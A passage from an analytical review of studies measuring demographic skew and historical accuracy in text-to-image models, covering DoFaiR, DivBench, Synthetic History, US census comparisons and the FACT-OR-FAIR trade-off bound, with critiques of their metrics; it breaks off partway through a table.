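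Stable Diffusion lost less accuracy on race than DALL·E 3, about three points of IDA with one instruction and five with the other. This may be because it follows added wording less closely. When Wan and colleagues later tested a remedy that adds historical facts to the prompt, Stable Diffusion couldn't produce meaningful pictures from the longer prompts. DALL·E 3's prompt rewriter, by contrast, can turn a short phrase into a description of each person. If so, the loss of accuracy grows as models get better at following instructions, but two models are too few to establish that.

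The researchers also compared pictures of the same event with and without a diversity instruction. With the instruction, DALL·E 3's pictures became more racially diverse in 54.7% of cases, and IDA fell in 63.8% of those cases. Gender diversity rose in 38.6% of cases, and IDA fell in 68.1% of those.

Some of this link between more diversity and less accuracy is arithmetic. The baseline pictures left out an average of about 3.4 of the seven races, of which only about 0.6 had been at the event. A model that adds one of the missing races without regard to history will therefore be wrong about five times in six, and the figures are consistent with DALL·E 3 doing roughly that. Adding a race that was at the event makes a picture more accurate, so diversity and accuracy don't conflict in every picture.

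### The headline percentages and the gender results

Wan and colleagues summarise their results as a 181.66% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity, alongside an 11.03% decrease in accuracy. The first number is a poor summary because it averages two very different increases in DALL·E 3's FDD, 57% for race and 307% for gender. The gender increase is so large mainly because it starts from a base of only 5.22%. In percentage points, the two increases are much closer, at 11 for race and 16 for gender.

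The 11.03% is also a relative change; IDA itself fell by about eight percentage points. Averaging the relative falls in IDA across race and gender and both instructions gives 11.35%. The published figure matches the fall for gender with the "irrespective" instruction alone, so it may be a mistake, though the difference hardly matters.

The gender results have more serious problems. With the "diverse gender groups" instruction, the table lists the same four scores for both models, to two decimal places. Two such different models would almost never produce identical results, so somebody presumably copied a row by mistake. The row probably belongs to DALL·E 3, which would mean the real Stable Diffusion result is missing. If each record produced one picture, the repeated scores fit a total of 143 pictures, while Stable Diffusion's other gender scores fit totals of 156 and 155, and DALL·E 3's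 baseline fits 134. DALL·E 3 also seems not to have produced a usable picture for every record. If so, its scores with and without instructions cover slightly different sets of events.

The counts in the appendix don't fit the scores either. The appendix lists 156 gender records in total, but 158 that involve men and 114 that involve women. That averages about 1.74 genders per record, so FDD could reach only about 13% even if every picture showed both men and women. Yet Stable Diffusion scored 16% without any instruction, and both models scored over 20% with one, so either the counts or the scores must be wrong.

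None of this affects the race results, which come from nearly four times as many records and contain no such contradiction. They are the part of DoFaiR to rely on. The 181.66% figure is best ignored because it gives gender the same weight as race.

### Why the baseline was so inaccurate

Without any diversity instruction, DALL·E 3 got about 65% of the race labels right. A picture with no people in it would do slightly better, with an IDA of about 68%, because the average record contains only 2.26 of the seven races and the picture would correctly leave out the rest.

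A less artificial comparison is a model that draws only white people, whatever the event. White people were present in 383 of the 600 race records. From the paper's counts, such a model would have an IDA of about 72% and a DDA of about 81%, both higher than DALL·E 3's scores with or without an instruction. Its FDD would be about −18%, roughly as far from zero as DALL·E 3's baseline. The model would score well despite being historically inaccurate, because most races are absent from most records and a model that shows few groups therefore avoids many errors. This makes DoFaiR's averages a bad way to rank models by their knowledge of history. They are better for comparing the same model with and without an instruction, though even then it helps to separate races wrongly shown from races wrongly left out.

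The records also list each group only as present or absent, so a group that made up 1% of an army is treated the same as one that made up 40%. A picture of six soldiers loses a mark for leaving out the 1% group, although most random samples of six soldiers from that army would leave it out too.

Much of the baseline error may come from FairFace, which misclassifies the race of about one generated face in five. If those mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the other labels, a picture of ten people of the same race would appear to contain 1.7 other races on average, close to the 1.89 false races in the average DALL·E 3 baseline picture. This is only a rough estimate, because DoFaiR's prompts ask for groups but the number of faces per picture surely varied. The comparison between pictures made with and without the diversity instruction is more reliable, unless FairFace is worse at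 recognising some races than others. If it is worse at recognising Latino faces than white ones, for example, an instruction that adds Latino people also adds classification mistakes, and the measured factuality tax is somewhat too high.

DALL·E 3's baseline probably already included diversity instructions, because Wan and colleagues used the default settings of OpenAI's API, which presumably left OpenAI's hidden prompt rewriting on. The experiment may therefore have measured the effect of adding a second instruction to a first, in which case the measured loss of accuracy would be smaller than the full loss from diversity interventions in DALL·E 3. The hidden rewriting can't explain much of the baseline error, though, since Stable Diffusion didn't rewrite prompts and its IDA for race was about the same.

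Some evidence also suggests that image models get historical demographics wrong even without diversity instructions. *Synthetic History* (2025) compared generated pictures of everyday activities in different centuries with GPT-4o's estimates of who would have taken part. FLUX.1, a newer downloadable model, drew too many men overall, even in cooking and dining scenes, where GPT-4o expected mostly women until the twentieth century. For education in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, it made the opposite mistake and drew mostly women. White people were generally too common, but scenes of religion and agriculture had sudden excesses of people who were not white. GPT-4o's estimates aren't historical records, so the exact sizes of these errors are unreliable. Still, a diversity policy can't easily explain errors in both directions.

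DALL·E 3 scored 92% on OpenAI's own test of historical accuracy, but that score is not comparable with the 65% here because OpenAI tested only uniform groups.

### Obedience or ignorance

One objection to the whole experiment is that scoring a picture of several races as an error seems unfair, because the prompt with the first instruction contains an explicit request for people at a historical event "from diverse racial groups".

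The objection is right about the model but misses the experiment's purpose, which is to imitate a commercial product, where the developer rather than the user asks for diversity. DoFaiR shows that adding the same words to every prompt makes historical pictures less accurate. It can't show whether DALL·E 3 had information about who attended the event and didn't use it, or lacked that information.

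The second instruction weakens the objection. It applies only "if all individuals can be" a member of the group irrespective of race, which is false for many historical groups, such as the delegates to the constitutional convention of 1787. A careful reader would conclude that the instruction didn't apply and leave the picture alone. DALL·E 3 lost just as much accuracy with this wording as with the direct request, which suggests that it, or the language model rewriting its prompts, responded to the mention of race regardless of whether the condition held.

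A later experiment on Stable Diffusion 3 fits the obedience explanation. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of reducing bias, using prompts that included roles only men have held, such as "the Pope" and "the King of France". Adding group words to the prompt produced pictures of women in these roles, while most of the other methods did not. The prompt-based method names a different group for each picture, so a model that draws a female pope when the prompt specifies a woman is following its instructions.

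### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated DoFaiR on models released in 2025 or 2026. Both of the models it tested are now obsolete, and it isn't clear whether newer ones would lose more or less factual accuracy when given diversity instructions.

*UniGenBench++* (2025), a general test of how well image models follow prompts, gives DALL·E 3 an overall score of 70.82 on long English prompts, against 83.94 for Qwen-Image, a newer open model. Almost half of that gap comes from drawing legible text. The two models are close on world knowledge, at 92.71 and 95.09. That category doesn't test who attended historical events, but the scores suggest that a model that follows prompts better may not know much more history. When told to diversify a historical scene, a model that improved only at following prompts might add groups who weren't there more reliably than DALL·E 3 did.

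*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a replication of DoFaiR. It steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 towards randomly chosen genders and races during generation, whatever the prompt was about. The prompts included "pope" and "samurai" as well as open ones such as "farmer". A smaller share of the depicted groups was correct than when a language model first decided which traits could vary. This supports DoFaiR's main finding with a newer model and a different kind of intervention, one that didn't ask for diversity in the prompt. But the test used only 60 short descriptions, few of which name a particular event, so it can't update DoFaiR's estimate of the factuality tax.

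Repeating the experiment today would also require a different baseline. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found that GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 mostly draw groups with a mix of skin tones even when the prompt doesn't ask for one, for example in pictures of "an agile team in a software engineering company". DoFaiR's prompts all ask for groups. If this default carried over to historical groups, much of the loss in factual accuracy would already be present in the pictures made without an added instruction, and a comparison like Wan and colleagues' wouldn't detect it. The near-perfect score of OpenAI's March 2025 model on uniform groups suggests that the default mostly doesn't carry over, at least in that model and on OpenAI's prompts.

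## Measurements of existing models: too little diversity and too much

The DoFaiR experiment by Wan and colleagues measured how much accuracy two models lost when the prompt asked for diversity. Other researchers have tested models as released, without adding anything to the prompt, and compared the people in the pictures with a list of facts, an estimate or a census. These comparisons can detect both too little diversity and too much.

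### A test for both faults

In July 2025 Friedrich and colleagues published DivBench, a set of 60 short descriptions of people. Before trying any remedies, they used it to test nine models: DALL·E 3, Adobe Firefly, Google's Imagen 3, two versions of FLUX.1 and four of Stable Diffusion. Each model generated 100 pictures per description, for a total of 54,000.

Twenty of the descriptions, such as "farmer" and "CEO", leave race and gender open. Another twenty fix the gender ("actress", "pope"), and the last twenty fix the race ("Maasai person", "Viking"). The researchers treated an attribute as fixed if the word implies it, if a rule requires it (only a baptised man can become pope), or if good records of the group contain no exceptions, as with US presidents, who have all been men. They checked these decisions against Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database of facts where a query for kings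 of France, for example, returns only men. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, then labelled the people in the images as female or male and as African, East Asian, Indian or Western.

DivBench's two main scores are precision and recall. Precision is the share of labels found in the pictures that are correct, so it falls when a model shows a group that the description rules out. Recall is the share of labels allowed by the description that appear in the pictures, so it falls when a model leaves out a possible group.

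For "pope", the only correct gender label is male. If all 100 pictures show men, precision and recall are both 100%. If some show women, the pictures contain two labels, one of them correct, so precision falls to 50% while recall stays at 100%. "CEO" allows both genders and all four races, which makes six labels. A model that draws only white men produces two labels, male and Western, and both are correct. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 2/6, or 33%. (This example pools race and gender. Friedrich and colleagues combine the two scores but don't give the formula.)

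Precision measures over-diversification and recall measures under-diversification, because they depend on different parts of the benchmark. An open description allows every label, so it can't lower precision. A description with one correct label can hardly lower recall, because a model only has to draw that group sometimes.

Friedrich and colleagues don't specify how many of the 100 pictures must show a group before it counts as present. If one is enough, a model that draws 99 male CEOs and one woman gets a perfect score for gender, and a model that draws a single female pope loses half its precision on that description. The scores would then show which groups a model ever draws, but little about how often it draws them.

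### Why Firefly came first

Nearly all the models had high precision. Recall varied widely and was mostly poor, so too little diversity was by far the more common fault. Imagen 3, which Google used to restore pictures of people after the Gemini incident, showed too few groups, as did DALL·E 3, FLUX.1 and every version of Stable Diffusion. A later Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, seems to have the same problem. In Balestri's audit, the classifier labelled none of the 1,600 people in that model's images as Black or Asian.

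Firefly was the exception. It drew inappropriate groups more often than the other models, which fits the Black Vikings that reporters got from it in March 2024. But it also had the highest recall, and it came first on the combined score, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores appear only in a chart, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a cautious model has 98% precision and 50% recall, while a model like Firefly has 85% and 80%. Their F1 scores are 66% and 82%. F1 weights precision and recall equally, and the second model gains 30 points of recall for a loss of 13 points of precision. F1 is also more sensitive to the lower of the two scores, so an extra point of recall would raise the cautious model's F1 nearly four times as much as an extra point of precision. Most models were already close to the maximum on precision, so recall largely decided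 the ranking.

F1 weights precision and recall equally, which is hard to justify for every use. A publisher of history textbooks should probably ignore F1 and choose the model with the highest precision, while a company making stock pictures of office workers would care more about recall. DALL·E 3 came second on F1 mainly because of its precision, which is nearly the opposite of how the top model came first.

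Models also did better when the description stated the gender, as "firewoman" does, than when they needed some knowledge to infer it, as with "pope". This matches the difference between explicit and factual prompts. DivBench's fixed descriptions include both kinds, so the generally high precision it reports probably overstates how well models handle history.

### Labels open to dispute

High precision is good only if the labels are right, and some of DivBench's are doubtful. It assigns a race, presumably Western, to "roman legionary", although the Roman army recruited around the whole Mediterranean. *A Genetic History of the Balkans from Roman Frontier to Slavic Migrations* reports DNA from three men of partly or wholly African descent who probably lived in the second or third century. One had entirely North African ancestry. Another had East African ancestry and was buried with an oil lamp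 showing an eagle, a symbol of Jupiter. These finds make it hard to call a picture of an African legionary inaccurate, although they don't establish that any of the three men was a soldier.

Wikidata can establish the gender of French kings because it lists all of them, but nobody has a list of Roman legionaries. Even in smaller groups, a race shared by most members isn't necessarily shared by all of them. DivBench also assigns a fixed race to "conquistador" and "suffragette", but Juan Garrido, a Black man, took part in the Spanish conquest of Mexico, and Sophia Duleep Singh, the daughter of an Indian maharaja, campaigned for women's votes in Britain. The fixed-race list also includes "Olympic medal winner", which looks like a plain mistake.

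Other choices in DivBench make the test too lenient or too strict. It treats "Wehrmacht soldier" as having a fixed gender but apparently no fixed race, so it would penalise an image of a woman in German uniform but might accept the Black and Asian soldiers that embarrassed Google. It classes "sumo wrestler" as open, so a model that draws only East Asian men gets a lower recall score, even though professional sumo excludes women. It also gives "sheikha" a fixed race, although none of its four race categories fits an Arab woman.

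These errors affect all nine models, and correcting a few of the 60 descriptions would probably not change the finding that under-diversification is the common fault. The finding that Firefly has lower precision is less certain, because a model that draws more groups is more likely to draw a Black conquistador or an Asian medallist, and some of its apparent mistakes may have been accurate pictures.

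### Everyday life in past centuries

While DivBench covers roles and groups, *Synthetic History* (published in 2025 and revised in 2026) tests what models produce when the prompt describes an ordinary activity and a date. Its dataset, HistVis, contains 30,000 pictures from three open models: Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell. The prompts all have the form "a person cooking dinner in the 18th century" and combine 100 activities with ten periods. The periods are the five centuries from the seventeenth to the twenty-first and five decades of the twentieth. Each model generated ten pictures per prompt.

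FairFace labelled the race and gender of the people in the pictures, and GPT-4o estimated what share of the participants in the activity at the time would plausibly have belonged to each group. The error is the difference between the estimated share and the share in the pictures. If GPT-4o estimates that 30% of cooks were men and half the people in the pictures are men, the image model over-represents men by 20 percentage points.

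FLUX.1 over-represented men in cooking and dining by 19 points on average. It over-represented white people in all 20 categories of activity, by an average of about 48 points, ranging from 19 for urban life to 68 for art. It also over-represented Middle Eastern people by about 20 points in scenes of religion, urban life and physical recreation, and by 13 points in agriculture.

The gender results are much less clear. According to the paper's text, FLUX.1 tends to draw too many men, but the paper's table shows a larger excess of women than of men in 16 of the 20 categories. Art is listed in the text as a category with too many men, but the table shows 44 points too many women. The text and table agree that FLUX.1 drew too many men cooking and too many women in education, so those two findings are more trustworthy than the general claim. The other models were also strongly skewed. Stable Diffusion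 XL drew 930 men and 70 women for the seventeenth century, while Stable Diffusion 3 drew about 700 women and 300 men for the 1950s.

All three models drew mostly white people in the earlier periods and showed more racial variety only in the most recent ones. Their pictures of the past also had a characteristic style. Of Stable Diffusion XL's 1,000 seventeenth-century pictures, 947 looked like engravings, and most of those from the other two models looked like paintings. Most images from that century in the training data are presumably European art, which would explain both the style and the white faces.

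This style creates a measurement problem because FairFace was trained on photographs, and an engraving contains no skin colour. The researchers discarded faces on which the classifier had low confidence, about 4% of the pictures. Its race labels matched DeepFace's 91% of the time in a sample of 5,000. But two classifiers trained on photographs could easily make the same mistakes on engravings. The race results are probably more reliable for the twentieth century than for the seventeenth.

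The models also got objects and clothing wrong. By the paper's automated count, about 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's nineteenth-century scenes and 25% of its 1930s scenes contained something from a later time, such as a smartphone or modern clothing. For Stable Diffusion XL, the rate was below 5% in most periods. These rates are rough, because the count agreed with people's majority judgements only 75% of the time. But headphones in an eighteenth-century room suggest that a model can respond to "listening to music" and largely ignore the date. Such a model would also be unreliable about who took part in an activity at different times.

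### A baseline without a place

The HistVis prompts name a period but no country, while GPT-4o was instructed to consider the whole world and avoid focusing on a region such as Europe. If a model drew every "person cooking dinner in the 18th century" as an English cook in an English kitchen, each picture could be historically accurate, but the model would still greatly over-represent white people.

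HistVis mostly measures the models' tendency to set the past in Europe. This is a demographic skew, since most people in the eighteenth century lived in Asia, but it differs from depicting an Asian woman as a Wehrmacht soldier, an error visible in a single image. Because the prompts did not name places, the study could not test whether the models depict the right people for eighteenth-century Delhi or Lima.

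The researchers checked GPT-4o's estimates against Our World in Data, a site that compiles long-run statistics, but found suitable data for only three of the 20 categories (education, agriculture and work) and only from the nineteenth century onwards. The site has no figures by race, so they asked GPT-4o about continents instead. Its estimates were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. The error was only 1.9 points for gender, but 17 points for Europe's share in the nineteenth century. They did not check any estimates for the seventeenth or eighteenth centuries, or the cooking estimates for any period.

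Replacing GPT-4o with another language model, LLaMA 3.2, produced very similar results. This shows that the findings don't depend on one company's model, but both models may make the same errors because they were trained on much of the same text. The instructions are also flawed because they list "Asian" alongside "East Asian" and "Southeast Asian" and omit Latino people, even though the results table has a column for them.

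Errors of this size can't explain an excess of 58 points for white people in agriculture. Europe had less than a third of the world's population throughout these centuries, so FLUX.1's default images of the past certainly show a much larger share of white people than there really was. Differences of five or ten points between activities deserve little weight.

### Portraits compared with the US census

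A census provides a firmer baseline for the present day. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared images from three models with official US figures. The prompts never mention race. They use 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, as in "a person from Baltimore" or "a person with the last name Chen". All three kinds of information correlate with race, and US courts have accepted them as evidence in discrimination cases. The researchers chose the occupations, places and surnames in which each racial group is most common, so the prompts should produce plenty of people from every group.

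FLUX.1 Schnell, Imagen 4 Fast and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo each generated 100 ID-style portraits per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the people into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, and Other. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the total variation distance between the pictures and the census, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of percentages. If a town is 60% White, 20% Black, 10% Asian and 10% Hispanic, and the pictures are 80%, 5%, 10% and 5%, the differences add up to 40 points and the distance is 0.20. This means 20 of the 100 portraits would have to show someone from a different group for the pictures to match the town.

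| Model | All prompts | Places | Occupations | Surnames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.302 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.299 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.523 |

The first two models are effectively tied. Even a perfectly accurate model would show some distance, because 100 people drawn at random rarely match a population exactly. For a prompt whose true mix resembled the US population, that distance would be about 0.06, and all three models score far above it.

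The averages conceal large differences between prompts. Surnames closely tied to a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, had distances below 0.1 on every model. Surnames common among Black Americans had much larger distances. "Charles" was one example, perhaps because the name itself doesn't indicate race to a model that has learned mostly from captions.

All three models drew too few Black people. The shortfall was most severe in Imagen 4 Fast, where Gemini labelled only 172 of about 15,000 portraits Black, or roughly 1%. The model fell short of the census Black share on every prompt where that share was above 5%, and the gaps were largest for places and surnames where it was over 40%. For Baltimore, a majority-Black city, it drew far too many white people. Mucher and colleagues also found that, on all three models, the portraits labelled Black resembled one another more than those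 of other groups did, a problem that counting people by race misses.

The figures for Black people are among the more reliable ones. In a check of 300 pictures, two of the researchers agreed with each other only slightly more than with Gemini. Most disagreements involved the Hispanic category, and 92% of those were over whether someone was Hispanic or instead White or Asian. Gemini tended to label people Hispanic whom the researchers saw as White, so Imagen 4 Fast's excess of White people would probably be larger if humans had labelled the pictures.

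Accurate results were not always diverse. "Software developer" was among the more accurate prompts because the models drew few Black or Hispanic people and the profession employs few. In early measurements, Stable Diffusion had grossly distorted the demographics of this occupation.

### Which population counts

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo came last in this comparison partly because it drew many more Asian people, including as CEOs and actors, than expected from the US figures. Mucher and colleagues point out that its output looks more like the world's population. Schools in Virginia and Singapore could therefore correctly rank the same three models in different orders.

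FLUX.1 Schnell was tested in both studies, and its results show how much the choice of reference population matters. It drew far too many white people relative to GPT-4o's estimates for the whole world, but came closest of three models to the US census. The studies also used different prompts, so the reference isn't the only possible explanation. Still, a model whose images default to US or European demographics will always look better when measured against those demographics.

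Even within one country, the right figure for comparison can be hard to find. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion and compared them with US labour statistics. Women were 8% to 20% of the "cleaners", depending on the model. The official statistics divide cleaners into janitors, of whom about 29% are women, and maids and housekeeping cleaners, of whom about 89% are. The models therefore showed too few women by 9 to 81 percentage points, depending on the model and on which official occupation is used. "Scientist" has a similar problem, because women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists.

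Changing the reference figure can change the size of an error considerably, but in most of these cases it doesn't change the direction. Every reasonable estimate of women's share of cleaners is higher than the share in the models' images, and across all 20 occupations the models underrepresented women by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

Mucher and colleagues decline to name census accuracy as the goal. They ask whether a model should reproduce the actual share of US lawyers who are Black, about 5%, or show a more equal future. For an open prompt, this is a choice between values that measurement can't settle. For a named event, the reference population is the people who were there, though it can be hard to find out who they were, as with the legionaries.

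### Inaccurate without an intervention

The open models in these studies are a rough test of whether images would be accurate if developers removed their diversity interventions, as someone looking at Gemini's soldiers might recommend. Researchers can run Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 without a hidden prompt rewriter, and none of the tested prompts asked for diversity. The models still depicted the past as mostly white, drew too few Black Americans and showed most cleaners as men.

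Removing interventions would probably help with prompts about famous, demographically uniform groups. DivBench found that models without Firefly's tendency to diversify images seldom gave popes or Vikings the wrong gender or race. However, many of these groups consist of white men, whom the models tend to draw by default. A model can get such a prompt right because its default happens to match the facts, but the same default misrepresents the people of Baltimore.

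None of the three main studies can identify what causes the errors. Firefly differs from Stable Diffusion in its training data, its design and whatever Adobe added to increase diversity, so its lower precision can't be attributed to any one of these. Testing products "as released" also means that the results for DALL·E 3, and perhaps Imagen 4, mix the model's defaults with the effects of the company's prompt rewriting. Even for the open models, outsiders don't know how the developers filtered or balanced the training pictures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's many Asian CEOs could come from a deliberate adjustment, the original data or the later training that made this version faster.

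## The mathematical trade-off and a test against national statistics

In the DoFaiR experiment, Wan and colleagues found that instructions asking for diversity made historical pictures less accurate. That result doesn't settle whether a model has to become less accurate to become more diverse. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *FACT-OR-FAIR*, proves that it does in one narrow sense. The paper also tests six language models and four image models against 19 American statistics.

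### Accuracy and evenness on the same question

The proof concerns questions with one right answer among k groups, such as which of four racial groups has the highest average income. A model answers the same question many times, in words or in pictures. The factuality score is its accuracy, meaning the share of answers that give the right group. The entropy score measures how evenly the answers are spread over all k groups, whichever one is right. If the groups' shares of the answers are p₁ to pₖ, it is

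entropy score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

The score is 0 when every answer gives the same group and 1 when every group comes up equally often. Equal shares are therefore the reference distribution, which is debatable. A model whose answers were 60% White, 20% Hispanic, 13% Black and 7% Asian, roughly the US mix of these four groups, would score only 0.78.

To find the highest entropy score that a given accuracy allows, suppose a share a of the answers gives the right group. The remaining share, 1 − a, goes to the other k − 1 groups. Huang and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for finding a maximum under a constraint. The derivative condition is the same for each wrong group, so at the maximum all the wrong groups have equal shares, (1 − a)/(k − 1) each. Putting those shares into the entropy formula gives the bound:

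g(a) = [−(1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1)) − a log a] / log k

With four groups and 70% accuracy, for example, the entropy score is highest, at about 0.68, when each of the three wrong groups gets 10% of the answers. With two groups and 90% accuracy, the highest possible score is about 0.47.

| Accuracy | Highest entropy score, two groups | Highest entropy score, four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
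| 70% | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A perfectly accurate model gives the same group every time, so its entropy score, which measures evenness, is 0. A model that chooses evenly among k groups is right only one time in k. Between these extremes, the highest possible entropy score falls as accuracy rises. This limit follows a concave curve (one that bends downwards everywhere), so it also holds for scores averaged over many questions.

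The result is sound, but it isn't specific to fairness or image models. Information theorists have used the same expression since the early 1950s to relate uncertainty to error rates.

### What the bound does not rule out

The bound applies only when both scores come from the same questions, so a model could be fully accurate on factual prompts and perfectly even on open ones without violating it.

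Suppose a developer's rule makes a model draw four groups equally often, whatever the prompt. The entropy score on open prompts is 1, but on prompts whose facts allow only one group, 75% of the figures are wrong on average. If the system switches the rule off for 90% of those factual prompts and then draws the right group, errors remain only in the other 10%. The average error rate on factual prompts falls to 0.10 × 75%, or 7.5%, while the entropy score on open prompts stays at 1.

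These illustrative numbers are optimistic because they hold only if the model draws the right people once the rule is off. If 20% of its figures were wrong even then, the average error would be 0.10 × 75% + 0.90 × 20%, or 25.5%, mostly from the model's own mistakes. A real system would also sometimes switch the rule off for an open prompt, which would bring back the model's default skew.

Huang and colleagues build their test around this separation. Their objective queries ask about a fact, and their subjective queries describe situations in which no group is the right answer. (Their abstract blurs the distinction at the start by offering Gemini's soldiers as an example of output that is "factually plausible yet socially harmful". The usual complaint about those pictures was that they were historically false.)

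### Nineteen statistics and ten models

The U.S. statistics cover economic topics such as employment and poverty, social topics such as education and crime, and health topics such as life expectancy and COVID-19 deaths. Each statistic yields two questions, one about the group with the highest value and one about the group with the lowest. The possible answers are either two genders or four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White).

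The language models answered each objective query three times. The image models made 20 pictures per query, and FairFace labelled the faces. The table shows accuracy on the objective queries and a combined fairness score on the subjective ones, both out of 100. GPT-4o had the highest overall score of the six language models. The last row shows the score that choosing groups at random would produce.

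| Model | Factuality, gender | Factuality, race | Fairness, gender | Fairness, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 54.6 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| DALL·E 3 | 58.4 | 30.3 | 96.4 | 84.9 |
| Midjourney | 48.9 | 25.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 52.0 | 22.5 | 98.6 | 74.4 |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] | 49.1 | 23.5 | 91.7 | 70.3 |
| Random choice | 50 | 25 | 100 | 100 |

The paper gives 30.36 for FLUX's fairness on race in subjective queries, but this must be a mistake. The paper's formula for the combined score reproduces the other image models' results but gives 70.3 for FLUX. The number 30.36 appears elsewhere in the paper as FLUX's distance from the theoretical limit, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong table. FLUX's fairness therefore falls from 81.2 on objective queries to about 70 on subjective ones, a much smaller drop than the paper's reported fall to 30.4.

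GPT-4o comes close to the ideal on gender. On the objective queries, its score is consistent with 86 correct answers out of 90, and its entropy score was only 3.1. On the basic subjective queries, its entropy score was 97.1. The model was near opposite ends of the curve depending on whether a question had a correct answer, which is the best evidence in the study that accuracy and even-handedness can coexist. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the subjective queries used randomised profiles of people. A model that chose by some other detail in the profile would also pick men and women about equally often.

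The language models' even-handedness was also easily disrupted. When Huang and colleagues added statistical evidence about a group to a subjective query, the models chose the matching group 11 to 28 percentage points more often than chance. A report of a recent news event had a smaller effect, about 4 to 7 points for gender and 10 to 19 for race. Facts supplied to make one answer accurate can therefore influence answers to subjective queries, where the model should not favor any group.

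On race, even GPT-4o was right only about half the time, with a score of 54.6. Huang and colleagues suggest that agencies define racial groups differently, which would make some of the reference answers debatable. DALL·E 3's score of 30.3 therefore seems less poor when compared with GPT-4o's score than with a perfect one.

The mathematical bound can't explain the image models' low accuracy. On the objective queries, DALL·E 3's entropy scores were 82.2 for gender and 79.2 for race. At those scores, the bound allows accuracy of about 74% on gender and 61% on race, but DALL·E 3 achieved only 58.4% and 30.3%. It could therefore have been more accurate without making the mix of genders and races in its images less even.

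### Whether a portrait can state a statistic

Huang and colleagues conclude that image models lack knowledge of the world. They may be right, but this test is a poor way to show it, because a portrait of one person can't show a rate for a whole group. A picture of a woman at work, for example, is not a false statement about women's employment rate. The test treats the picture as choosing one group in answer to a question, which is an odd task for a system made to draw scenes.

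A model that drew people in their real proportions would also do badly. Suppose a country has equal numbers of men and women, and 65% of the men and 55% of the women have jobs. Men are then 54% of the people with jobs, and women are 56% of those without. If a model treated the questions as requests for typical people with and without jobs and matched these proportions, it would pick the "right" gender about 55% of the time. DALL·E 3 scored slightly higher across all the gender questions.

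The difference between a rate and a head count can be larger for race. White Americans have a low poverty rate, but they are the largest group among poor Americans because there are so many of them. Most people in a representative set of pictures of poor Americans would belong to groups that are wrong answers on the test.

A model that draws the same mix of men and women every time will average 50% on gender, the same as chance, even if it draws only men. This is because every statistic comes with a "highest" and a "lowest" question, and with two genders the right answer to one is the wrong answer to the other. Three of the image models kept roughly the same mix across the objective queries, and they scored between 48.9% and 52.0%. DALL·E 3's mix changed much more, perhaps because a language model rewrites its prompts, but the changes were only slightly more often right than wrong.

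For race, 25% is the right baseline only if a model draws all four groups equally often or each group is the answer equally often. A model that nearly always drew white people would score the percentage of questions whose answer is "White". On many American statistics, white Americans are in the middle, with Asian or Black Americans at the extremes. DALL·E 3 may have beaten 25% partly because it drew fewer white people than the other models, which could raise its score even if it had learned the statistics no better than they had.

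### A fairness score that an all-male model can pass

The combined fairness score has two ingredients. One is the entropy score, E. The other, C, measures how similar the mix of groups stays from one query to another, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). With both on a scale from 0 to 1, the published scores fit this formula:

fairness = 1 − (1 − E)(1 − C)

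A model's fairness score is 100% if either E or C is perfect. A model that draws only men has E = 0, but its mix never changes, so C = 1 and its score is 1 − (1 × 0), or 100%.

There is an argument for giving credit for consistency, but doing so ignores the complaint that began the research on demographic skew, which is that some groups hardly appear at all. A model that draws both rich and poor people as men isn't associating men with wealth, so in that respect it treats the genders alike. This is close to difference-unaware fairness, which also looks for output that stays the same when something else changes.

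The problem affects the real results. Midjourney had the best gender fairness score of the four image models, 99.0, although its entropy score was only 74.4, similar to that of a model that drew about four people of one gender for every one of the other. DALL·E 3 was more balanced, with an entropy score of 87.3, but its fairness score was lower because its gender mix varied more between queries.

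SDXL-Turbo's fairness score of 98.6 is even harder to accept. The model is a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, and Gupta and Brown found that 81% of the people in Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of 20 occupations were men, the highest share among the four model generations they tested. Even for occupations held mostly by women, 65.5% of its pictures showed men. The two studies used different prompts and slightly different models, but a measure on which SDXL-Turbo is almost perfectly fair is of little use for detecting this kind of skew.

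Huang and colleagues also average each model's factuality on objective queries and its fairness on subjective ones into an overall score. DALL·E 3 scores highest among the image models at 67.5, but random choice would score 68.75. The entropy scores are more informative than this average and should be read separately for each kind of query.

### Comparing sets of pictures with statistics

A set of pictures can represent a statistic because its mix of people can match the real shares, which a single portrait can't do. When image models are tested this way, they reflect much more of the real world than their scores on Huang and colleagues' questions suggest.

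*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial image models on the same 75 prompts about people at work. One of them, FLUX1.1 [pro], had scored 49.1 on Huang and colleagues' gender questions. The figures below are the average percentages of men in real workforces and in the pictures.

| Type of profession | US workforce | Global workforce | Generated pictures |
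|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female | 17.0 | 19.7 | 22.5 |
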